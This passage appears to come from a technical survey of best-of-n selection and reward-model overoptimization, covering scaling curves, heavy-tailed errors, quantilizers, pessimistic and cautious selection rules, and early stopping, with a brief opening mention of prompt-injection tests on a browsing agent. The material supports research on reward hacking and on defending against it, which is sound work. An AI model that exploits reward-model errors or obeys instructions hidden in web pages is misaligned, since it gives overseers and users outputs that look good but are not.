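Like WebGPT, OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, browses the web and cites sources, but it learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Another model graded its responses against known answers or, for open-ended tasks, a list of criteria. These grades replace WebGPT's prediction of which answer raters would prefer. This helps when the correct answer is known, but grades for open-ended reports still depend on someone's criteria. OpenAI also tested attacks that hide instructions to the model in a web page, which WebGPT's preference tests had not covered. In text-only tests, these attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of attempts before OpenAI added protections and in at most 0.5% afterwards.

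Other developers have made similar changes. The agent in *DeepDive* (2025) can search, click and open pages, and its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on automatically generated questions. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reduces the actions to searching and browsing. Some systems still use imitation as a first stage. The agent in *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) learned from examples before reinforcement learning, which improved its results on every benchmark tested. But after reinforcement learning, the model making the proposals is no longer a copy of people, so a cap on selection from it doesn't limit how far the system departs from human behaviour.

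Later web agents also make repeated attempts and often use the model's own confidence to choose among them. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of difficult web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of questions correctly with one attempt. Taking the most confident of 16 answers raised this to 24.6%, although at least one of the 16 was correct for 38.3% of the questions. *BrowseConf* (2025) uses confidence to decide whether to make another attempt. Its agents averaged between two and six attempts per question and generally matched or beat methods that always made ten.

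## What happens to true quality as best-of-n uses more samples

WebGPT's developers expected their scores to become misleading for n much larger than 64. Finding the point where more samples start to reduce true quality requires measuring it at many values of n, including very large ones.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had already seen such a decline in another task, summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, varied the strength of the KL penalty, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse as optimization increased, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The team also found that when best-of-n selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure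 of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve with human judges would be expensive, because the differences between nearby values of n are small and each point needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true value.

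In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used the smaller models' scores to select answers. The base policy was a version of GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that imitated human-written demonstrations. Both the gold model and the smaller model could score every answer, so the effect of selection was easy to measure. On average, the selected answer's gold score rose with n and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

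Results for single questions are less regular. The paper tracks one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter reward model to choose the answer.

| n | Selected answer | Score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
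| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | An explanation of potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The system selected the right answer from ten samples but not from 30. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole answer above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't account for differences between the gold labels and what people want. Quality as judged by people might peak at a different n.

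### The fitted curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues set the base policy's average gold score to zero and found that the average for best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. They chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

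The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The number of samples n at the peak satisfies log n − (n−1)/n = d², so n ≈ e^(d²+1) when n is large.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 (round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not fitted values), the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to n = 147.

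| n | KL (nats) | d | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 samples give about as much as four. The peak is so flat that a designer loses little by using far fewer samples than the best n. The best n is very sensitive to β. It would be 43 with β = 0.3 and about 1,400 with β = 0.2.

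In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and larger reward models reached better gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

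Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a base policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger imitator started from a higher score and gained less from selection. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. If the result holds more widely, a team that improves its imitator but keeps its reward model has no reason to change n.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and took more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

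### Errors unrelated to true value

The top-scoring proposal among many is likely to have an error in its favour. For example, suppose that each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's true value averages about 1.8.

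The winner is much worse than its score suggests, and worse than the 2.5 that an error-free score would have found. But drawing more proposals still helps. At n = 10,000 the average score is 5.4 and the average true value is 2.7. If the error has a different variance, the true value's share of the winner's score is

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, for example, the error contributes four fifths of the winner's score, but the true value still rises with n. Gao and colleagues prove the general identity behind this example and conclude that independent normal errors can't explain the decline in true quality they measured.

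Heavy-tailed errors behave differently, because an enormous error isn't much rarer than a large one. Suppose half of all drafts are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1, so the base average is 0. The reward model adds an error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. To score above 10, a good draft needs an error above 9 and a bad draft needs one above 11, which is 55% as likely. So only 65% of the drafts that score above 10 are good.

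| Score threshold | Average draws needed | Share of accepted drafts that are good | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 96.4% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99 | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 942 | 64.6% | 0.29 |
| 100 | about 1 million | 51.5% | 0.03 |

A little selection works very well here, but further selection gradually undoes the benefit. If the errors were standard normal, an error above 11 would be about 600 million times rarer than one above 9, so practically every draft that scored above 10 would be good.

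Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for threshold acceptance. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The error X and the true value V are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for it. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
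- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

In that case, the average true value of accepted proposals returns to the base average as the threshold rises. A companion theorem covers errors with tails so light that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as with normal errors. If these errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value of accepted proposals grows without limit as the threshold rises.

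Both results carry over to best-of-n when scores are continuous. Given the second-highest score, the winner has the same distribution as a base proposal that scores above it. Best-of-n is therefore threshold acceptance with the second-highest score as the threshold, which rises as n grows.

The same paper shows that limiting KL divergence does not protect against heavy tails. A policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while barely diverging from the base if it occasionally picks a proposal with an enormous score. A likelihood-ratio cap rules this out, because the policy would have to make those extremely rare proposals far more likely than the base does.

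### Errors that depend on the proposal

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Random sampling could miss very rare extremes, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that best-of-n would practically never draw it. Using it only 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and would raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

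Quality fell in OpenAI's experiments, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of true value, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

An example adapted from their paper shows how much independence matters. True values are standard normal. The reward model's score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary proposals, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But a very high score nearly always belongs to an ordinary proposal with a large positive error, because excellent proposals are rarer than large errors. Proposals that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, while those that score above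 3 average only 0.34.

The paper gives the eventual average in this example as 0. It should be 1, because even among ordinary proposals the better ones are more likely to exceed a very high threshold. Either way, selection can't produce the unlimited improvement that independent errors would allow, and raising the threshold from 1 to 3 makes the results worse.

Answer length can realistically cause such errors. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length itself is good. Selection then favours answers longer than almost any in the training data, even though extra length no longer helps at that point. Gao and colleagues expect most of the β term to come from failures of this kind, in which selection moves outside the range where the score was reliable. Stiennon and colleagues had found a bias towards length in their reward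 model. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The decline is therefore avoidable even when scores are noisy. If a designer could replace each score with the average true value of proposals with that score, picking the highest would never make the expected result worse as n grew. In the example, that would mean ranking a score of 3 below some lower scores. The designer would need to know where the reward model is unreliable, and the original comparisons may contain little information about that.

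### Stronger reward models and more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger models to find out how the best achievable quality depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions from a 4-billion-parameter model.

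Their theory treats true values as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers. If a share p of all possible answers suits any given question, the data can help rank only about 2pM candidates for it. Selection can't be expected to do better than the best of those. A separate argument limits the gain from moving K nats away from the base policy. Together they give

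gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When K is the smaller term, the limit is proportional to √K, which matches the straight initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curve. When the data are the constraint, further selection can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). For best-of-n, this means that the useful number of samples grows as a power of M, and their proofs allow any rate from √M to M. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the theory indicates how n should grow with M but doesn't give a value for n.

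In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score that each reward model reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a line in M explained 57.1%. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so those data aren't enough to determine the exact formula, although √(log M) fit better for the two larger models. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the peak still grew in roughly the same way.

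Returns to data therefore diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. If the trend continued, another improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The judge was again a model, so the experiment measures how hard it is to learn a large reward model's preferences, and human preferences may be harder.

### Estimating the best n

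A developer can't determine which n to use for a particular product from these curves or from the score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems from three language models, and selected among them with a general-purpose reward model. As n increased, the average score of the selected answers rose, while the share that were correct peaked and then fell. True value here was correctness, so the decline doesn't depend on a gold model's judgement.

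One proposal is to estimate the quality of best-of-n from records of ordinary use. Suppose a developer has sent customers single, unselected replies and recorded how well each one worked. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply by n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of fresh drafts that the reply outscores. The developer can estimate F for each recorded reply by drawing more drafts for the same request and scoring them. The average of the recorded outcomes, weighted by these multipliers, estimates how well best-of-n would have worked. The developer doesn't need the language model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

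For example, a reply that outscores 90% of fresh drafts gets a weight of 2.9 for n = 4, 3.3 for n = 16 and 0.08 for n = 64. At n = 64, nearly all the weight goes to replies in the top few per cent, so an estimate from 1,000 recorded replies is only about as precise as a plain average of 31 replies.

To get a more precise estimate from the same records, Schweisthal and colleagues add a second model that predicts how well any reply would work. They estimate its average prediction for the winner of n drafts, then use the weighted records to correct the prediction errors. The correction keeps the estimate valid in large samples even if the second model is poor, and a good model makes the estimate more precise. The same pool of extra drafts works for every n, because the method averages over all groups of n drafts in the pool.

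The simplest way to choose n is to take the value with the highest estimated quality, but when estimates are noisy, a large n may have the highest estimate by chance. Under a more cautious rule, the developer calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement over a single draft at each n, adjusted for the comparison of many values. The developer then picks the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero. With enough data, this rule has a high probability of doing no worse on average than the unselected model.

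This protection covers only the outcome the developer recorded, and it misses harms too rare to appear in the records. For those, the developer still has to rely on the likelihood-ratio cap.

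## Accepting any good-enough proposal versus taking the top score

The safety of accepting any good-enough proposal depends on how many proposals pass the threshold. A strict threshold can be as dangerous as best-of-n with a very large n, even though best-of-n looks greedier.

### The two rules at the same cap

Suppose a share w of the base policy's proposals pass the threshold. The system returns a passing proposal a on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one is a, which has probability (1 − w)^(k−1)·p(a). Summing over k gives p(a)/w, and proposals that fail have probability zero. A quantilizer with q = w assigns the same probabilities, so threshold acceptance is a quantilizer. It takes 1/w draws on average.

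If only the top 1% of proposals pass, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, the same limit as for best-of-100. The table compares the two rules for continuous scores.

| | Threshold that the top 1% pass | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 100 | 100 |
| Average percentile of the pick | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Chance that the pick is in the top 0.01% | 1.00% | 0.995% |
| Chance that the pick is in the top 1% | 100% | 63% |
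| Chance that the pick is between the 98th and 99th percentiles | 0% | 23% |
| KL divergence from the base (nats) | 4.61 | 3.62 |

If the reward model's worst errors are all in the top 0.01%, both rules pick one about 1% of the time. More generally, best-of-100 is never more likely than this threshold to pick from the top slice of the ranking, if that slice is 1% or smaller. So taking the maximum is no riskier at equal pressure if the harmful proposals are at the top. It is riskier only if they rank just below the threshold, because best-of-100 sometimes picks one of them when none of its samples pass.

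The comparison changes if the designer wants a certain average percentile instead of a certain cap. To match best-of-100's average of 99.0, a threshold can accept anything in about the top 2%. It takes 50.5 draws on average, has a cap of 50.5, and picks from the top 0.01% half as often as best-of-100 does.

A system that returns one of its own draws can't raise a proposal's probability by a factor larger than the average number of draws it makes for that prompt. It can return a proposal a only if it has drawn a, and the expected number of times it draws a is p(a) multiplied by the average number of draws. This holds for any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future draws.

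### More computing, harder prompts and the option to decline

With ten times as much compute, a best-of-100 system can become a best-of-1,000 system, which raises its cap to 1,000. A threshold system with the same increase finds a passing proposal sooner, but its output distribution stays the same as long as it takes the first passing proposal or a random one rather than the best.

A fixed threshold makes rare mistakes more likely on hard prompts because the system goes through more drafts before one passes. Suppose 10% of drafts pass on an ordinary request and 0.1% on a hard one, and that one draft in 100,000 on either contains a serious mistake that the reward model scores highly. The system sends the mistake once in 10,000 ordinary requests and once in 100 hard ones. Best-of-n draws n drafts for every request, so its chance of sending the mistake is at most n in 100,000 for both.

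A limit on the number of draws fixes this if the system can also decline to answer, unlike plain best-of-n. With a limit of 100, it nearly always answers the ordinary request but answers the hard one only 9.5% of the time, so it gives the mistaken answer to about one in 1,000 hard requests. Someone else has to deal with the requests it declines, as with the imitator that asks for help. When the system does answer a hard request, one in 100 answers still contains the mistake. This problem becomes serious with difficult mathematics and code.

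### A pessimistic rule that more samples can't spoil

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect score. It assumes that scores and true values lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that the designer can sample proposals from the base policy and score them. The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between score and true value over the base policy's proposals.

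Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by how far its average true value falls short of some better policy's. The difficulty of matching that policy depends on its coverage coefficient C, which is the policy's probability of an action divided by the base probability, averaged over the actions the policy takes. A policy that picks at random from the best 1% of proposals has C = 100. They prove that when C is at least 16, no rule can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √C·ε.

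Their guarantee for best-of-n has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √n·ε.

The first part shrinks as n grows, because the system is more likely to draw a proposal as good as the better policy's. The second part grows because selection can favor proposals that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose the model is exact except on one proposal in 10,000, where it gives a worthless answer the top score of 1. Then ε is only 0.01, but best-of-10,000 picks a worthless answer 63% of the time.

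Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, again leaving out the other factors, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues show that this is a limitation of best-of-n itself, not of their proof. It arises because n must be large enough to find good proposals but small enough to limit the departure from the base, and no single value does both well.

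Their alternative, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It multiplies each proposal's base probability by

max(0, (score − t)/b).

The designer chooses b, and the system calculates the cutoff t that makes these multipliers average 1. This distribution maximizes the average score minus b times the χ² divergence from the base. For the shop's ten replies and b = 10, the cutoff is 56, and the system sends the refund promise 37% of the time, the offer of a replacement 25%, and one of the four replies scored 74, 68, 63 and 57 the rest of the time. The softmax policy, with a KL penalty of the same strength, sent the refund promise 61% of the time.

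To sample from the distribution, the system draws n proposals and uses their scores to estimate t. It then draws up to n more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. This is rejection sampling in the strict sense. Like a threshold rule, it rejects every proposal below t, but it accepts those above t more often the higher they score. In the shop, the system would need 4.4 draws on average to get an acceptance. If it rejects all n, it returns one more draw without checking its score.

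The multipliers grow in proportion to the score. When the maximum score is ten times b, as here, none can exceed 11, so a few dozen draws are enough. The softmax policy's multipliers grow exponentially, so sampling from it this way could take on the order of e^10, or 22,000, draws.

With the best b, the shortfall is proportional to √C·ε, which no rule can beat by more than a constant factor. Once n is large enough, further draws don't weaken this guarantee. True value can still fall somewhat as n grows if it started above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. But the best b depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

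Huang and colleagues tested the rule on questions with a correct answer, using four reward models of increasing size. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K (school mathematics) and 4 points for MATH (harder mathematics).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic rule |
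|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Only the first GSM8K comparison shows a clear difference. Heavy selection with a weak reward model made the answers worse than no selection, and the pessimistic rule prevented that. But the comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best b they found for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A team that also tuned n might see no advantage from the pessimistic rule.

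The theory explains part of this. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its largest likelihood ratio equals its average ratio. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n then does nearly as well as any rule can. They expect a bigger difference where quality comes in degrees, as with the correctness of whole proofs, but left that to later work.

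### Why another analysis finds best-of-n optimal

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n more favorably than the earlier paper did, although Block co-wrote both. They measure success by win rate against the base policy, judged by true value rather than score, and the reward model's error by e, the share of random pairs of base proposals that it ranks in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

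Their bound on the lost win rate has two parts. The first grows like n·e and is Taylor's bound on harm in another form. Let a proposal's error rate be the chance that the reward model misorders it against a fresh draw. The average error rate under the base is e, so a rule with a cap of n can raise it to at most n·e. The second part shrinks as n grows. It is the probability that the better policy assigns beyond what a cap of roughly n would allow.

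The two papers don't contradict each other, because one is about win rate and the other is about average true value. A system that moves from the 99th percentile of true quality to the 99.99th raises its win rate by only about one percentage point, but its average true value could rise enormously. So a system judged by win rate has little to gain from a very large n, and can avoid most of the resulting errors by using a smaller one. If the system is judged by average value instead, it may have to search for rare, very valuable proposals. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n falls short relies on examples with such proposals.

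Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural measure. Developers train reward models on comparisons, which give only an order, and it isn't clear that a numerical true value exists beyond that order. Doubling every score also changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. This argument works well for a chat assistant whose users compare two answers, but poorly for an agent that might do serious damage, because rare disasters barely change a win rate, as with WebGPT. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about average true value.

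Best-of-n's win rate falls if n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant. The designer chooses a cap M, and the system draws N proposals and picks at random from the best N/M, rounded up. This is ordinary best-of-N when N is at most M, and a sampled version of Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M when N is larger. They derived the rule by penalizing any probability that exceeds M times the base probability.

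The guarantee for this variant includes one term proportional to M·e and another proportional to 1/N. Extra draws shrink only the second term, so they can only help, and in this sense the variant eliminates overoptimization. But a team that sets M too high will overoptimize no matter how many proposals it draws. The guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. If the model misorders a quarter of all pairs, M·e reaches 1, the largest possible loss of win rate, at M = 4.

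Sriraman and Block prove that Huang and colleagues' rule can lose arbitrarily many times more win rate than this variant, even with the best b. They still expect developers to prefer plain best-of-n unless quality must hold up as N grows, because M needs tuning just as n does. Designers worried about rare harm have another reason to use the variant, because Taylor's bound applies to it whichever measure of success they prefer.

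### Choosing less greedily among the same drafts

A system can also draw n proposals and sometimes choose one that doesn't have the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which picks each of the n drafts with probability proportional to exp(s·score). At s = 0 the choice is random, and as s grows the rule approaches best-of-n. If the shop's four drafts score 52, 68, 81 and 93 and s is 0.1, the system sends them 1%, 6%, 22% and 71% of the time. The cap is still n, because the output is one of n draws. If n grows while s stays fixed, the output distribution approaches the softmax policy, so extra samples eventually stop adding pressure here too.

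Another of their methods, Best-of-Poisson, runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It closely approximates the softmax policy using only the parameter μ. When scores are converted to percentiles, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the softmax policy's at the same average score. Its cap is μ + 1, which is also the average n.

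To choose how strongly to select, Khalaf and colleagues use a theorem about the curve of average true value against selection pressure. Under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, this curve either always moves in one direction or turns exactly once, provided that true value, plotted against the percentile of the score, itself turns at most once. They state the theorem without that condition, for any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too broad. Suppose the proposals between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score are worth 1, as are those in the top 0.1%, and the rest are worth nothing. The average true value under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice.

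The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the selection strength at which true value peaks. It needs a set of outputs with both scores and true values, which a developer has to collect only once. The true values might come from a stronger but more expensive judge. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune finds the strength at which score and true value are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. Below that strength, outputs with higher scores are still better on average, so selecting harder helps. If true value rises and falls more than once as selection strength increases, the algorithm could settle on the wrong point.

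In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set true value equal to the score except among the highest-scoring responses, where true value fell as the score rose. When this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n at its best strength setting achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n at the same n, for n of around 50 or more. A developer could also avoid much of the loss by drawing fewer samples.

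A more realistic test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. The researchers scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n's results improved and then got worse as n grew, soft best-of-n with a tuned strength reached the same peak and stayed there. With some reward models, any selection made the results worse.

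### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

All of these rules limit how hard the system selects, but none identifies which scores are likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to find those scores. They assume that a reward model is reliable on typical answers and makes its worst errors on unusual ones. They criticize Huang and colleagues' rule as too conservative because it penalizes all departures from the base equally, including those that lead to better answers.

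Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers at one of its middle layers, from the text of an answer. The network trains on ordinary answers from the base policy, which need no labels. It predicts well on similar answers and badly on strange ones. At selection time, the system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's score, then picks the answer with the highest result. Reinforcement learning researchers had used the same kind of error as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty, which they call caution.

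They tested it with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, for n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two sets, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (other kinds of reasoning problems), show how well it transfers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
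|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution limited the decline and, unlike the pessimistic rule, also raised the peak. It didn't remove the decline, though, and the combined method still lost 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, which suggests that using the reward model's scores made the choices worse there.

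Accuracy depends on which features the predictor imitates. When Yu and colleagues had it imitate a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse, apparently because it predicted the features of strange answers too well. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows with n, but only in a simplified setting where true value is a linear function of the answer's features.

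In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about quantities of laundry first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the final line that the prompt asked for. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from following the required format rather than from better reasoning.

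The penalty also doesn't prevent mistakes that the base policy makes often. One in ten of the shop's drafts promises the refund, so a predictor trained on those drafts would not flag the promise as unusual.

### Stopping early

A threshold is also the optimal stopping rule when each draw carries a penalty. Suppose the best proposal so far is at percentile u of the base distribution, written as a number from 0 to 1. Another draw beats it with probability 1 − u, and by (1 − u)/2 on average when it does, so the expected improvement is (1 − u)²/2. If the penalty per draw is c on the same scale, the system should stop once u reaches 1 − √(2c). For c = 0.00005, that is the 99th percentile, so the optimal searcher is a 0.01-quantilizer. Because this threshold is a percentile for each prompt and not a fixed score, it selects equally strongly on easy and hard prompts.

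Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, calculate that stopping in this way reaches the same average percentile as best-of-40 with 48.75% fewer draws. The difficulty is time. A server can generate 40 drafts at once, while drawing one at a time makes the customer wait for each in turn. They therefore allow at most two batches. After the first, the system draws a second only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the extra drafts and the extra waiting. The expected improvement from N more drafts is

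N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

With N = 40, the expected gain from a second batch is 2.9 percentile points if the first batch's best draft is at the 95th percentile and 0.2 points if it is at the 99th. The formula also lets the system choose the best size for the second batch. The system predicts how long the second batch will take from how long the first took, because a busy server will probably still be busy a moment later.

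The system has to estimate the true percentile of its best draft. A curve fitted to the first batch's scores overestimates this percentile and would make the system stop too soon, so Jacobson and colleagues trained a second model on other prompts to correct the estimate.

The researchers tested the method in simulation, using stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. When delay carried no penalty, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer drafts, or 25.0% fewer when given the true percentiles. When delay carried a high penalty and a batch's time grew in proportion to its size, the method reduced the combined penalty for drafts and time by 28.2%, while a version that ignored the measured delay reduced it by 9.9%. When batches of every size took equally long, there was almost no reduction. The researchers haven't tested the method on a live server,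 and they measured only the reward model's ranking, not the true quality of the answers.

By the earlier argument about draws, a rule that makes fewer draws on average saves computing and also lowers the cap on how much selection can increase the risk of a rare disaster. Under the latency rule, selection pressure depends on server traffic, so the same request gets less selection at a busy time of day.

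Other rules save computation in different ways. AdaBoN also draws two batches, but it divides a fixed budget among many prompts, giving more drafts to those where extra drafts are predicted to help. Speculative Rejection stops generating drafts that score poorly partway through. It needs a reward model that can score unfinished drafts, and it may discard a draft that starts badly but would have ended well.

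## Game and robot controllers trained on human demonstrations

The selection rules compared so far were mostly used to choose among written answers, where a bad choice affects only one reply. In a game or robot controller, each action changes the situation in which the next choice is made. Researchers can train the base policy on recordings of people at the controls, then test the whole design by checking whether it completes a task, such as driving a car to the finish or opening a drawer.

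### What the demonstrations have to show

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into two parts,

U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a).

U is the stated reward, which the designer writes down, and I is whatever the stated reward omits. The agent never sees I, but it has demonstrations drawn from a distribution D. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if

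average of I(a) over D ≥ −k,

which means that the demonstrators lose at most k on average on the things the stated reward leaves out. A good teacher may forget to mention something, but then has to get it right when demonstrating.

The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be.

| Limit on the omitted part I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
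|---|---|---|
| Never above c, losses unlimited | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average stated reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, gains unlimited | Optimizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest stated reward − c, or demonstrators' average stated reward − k |
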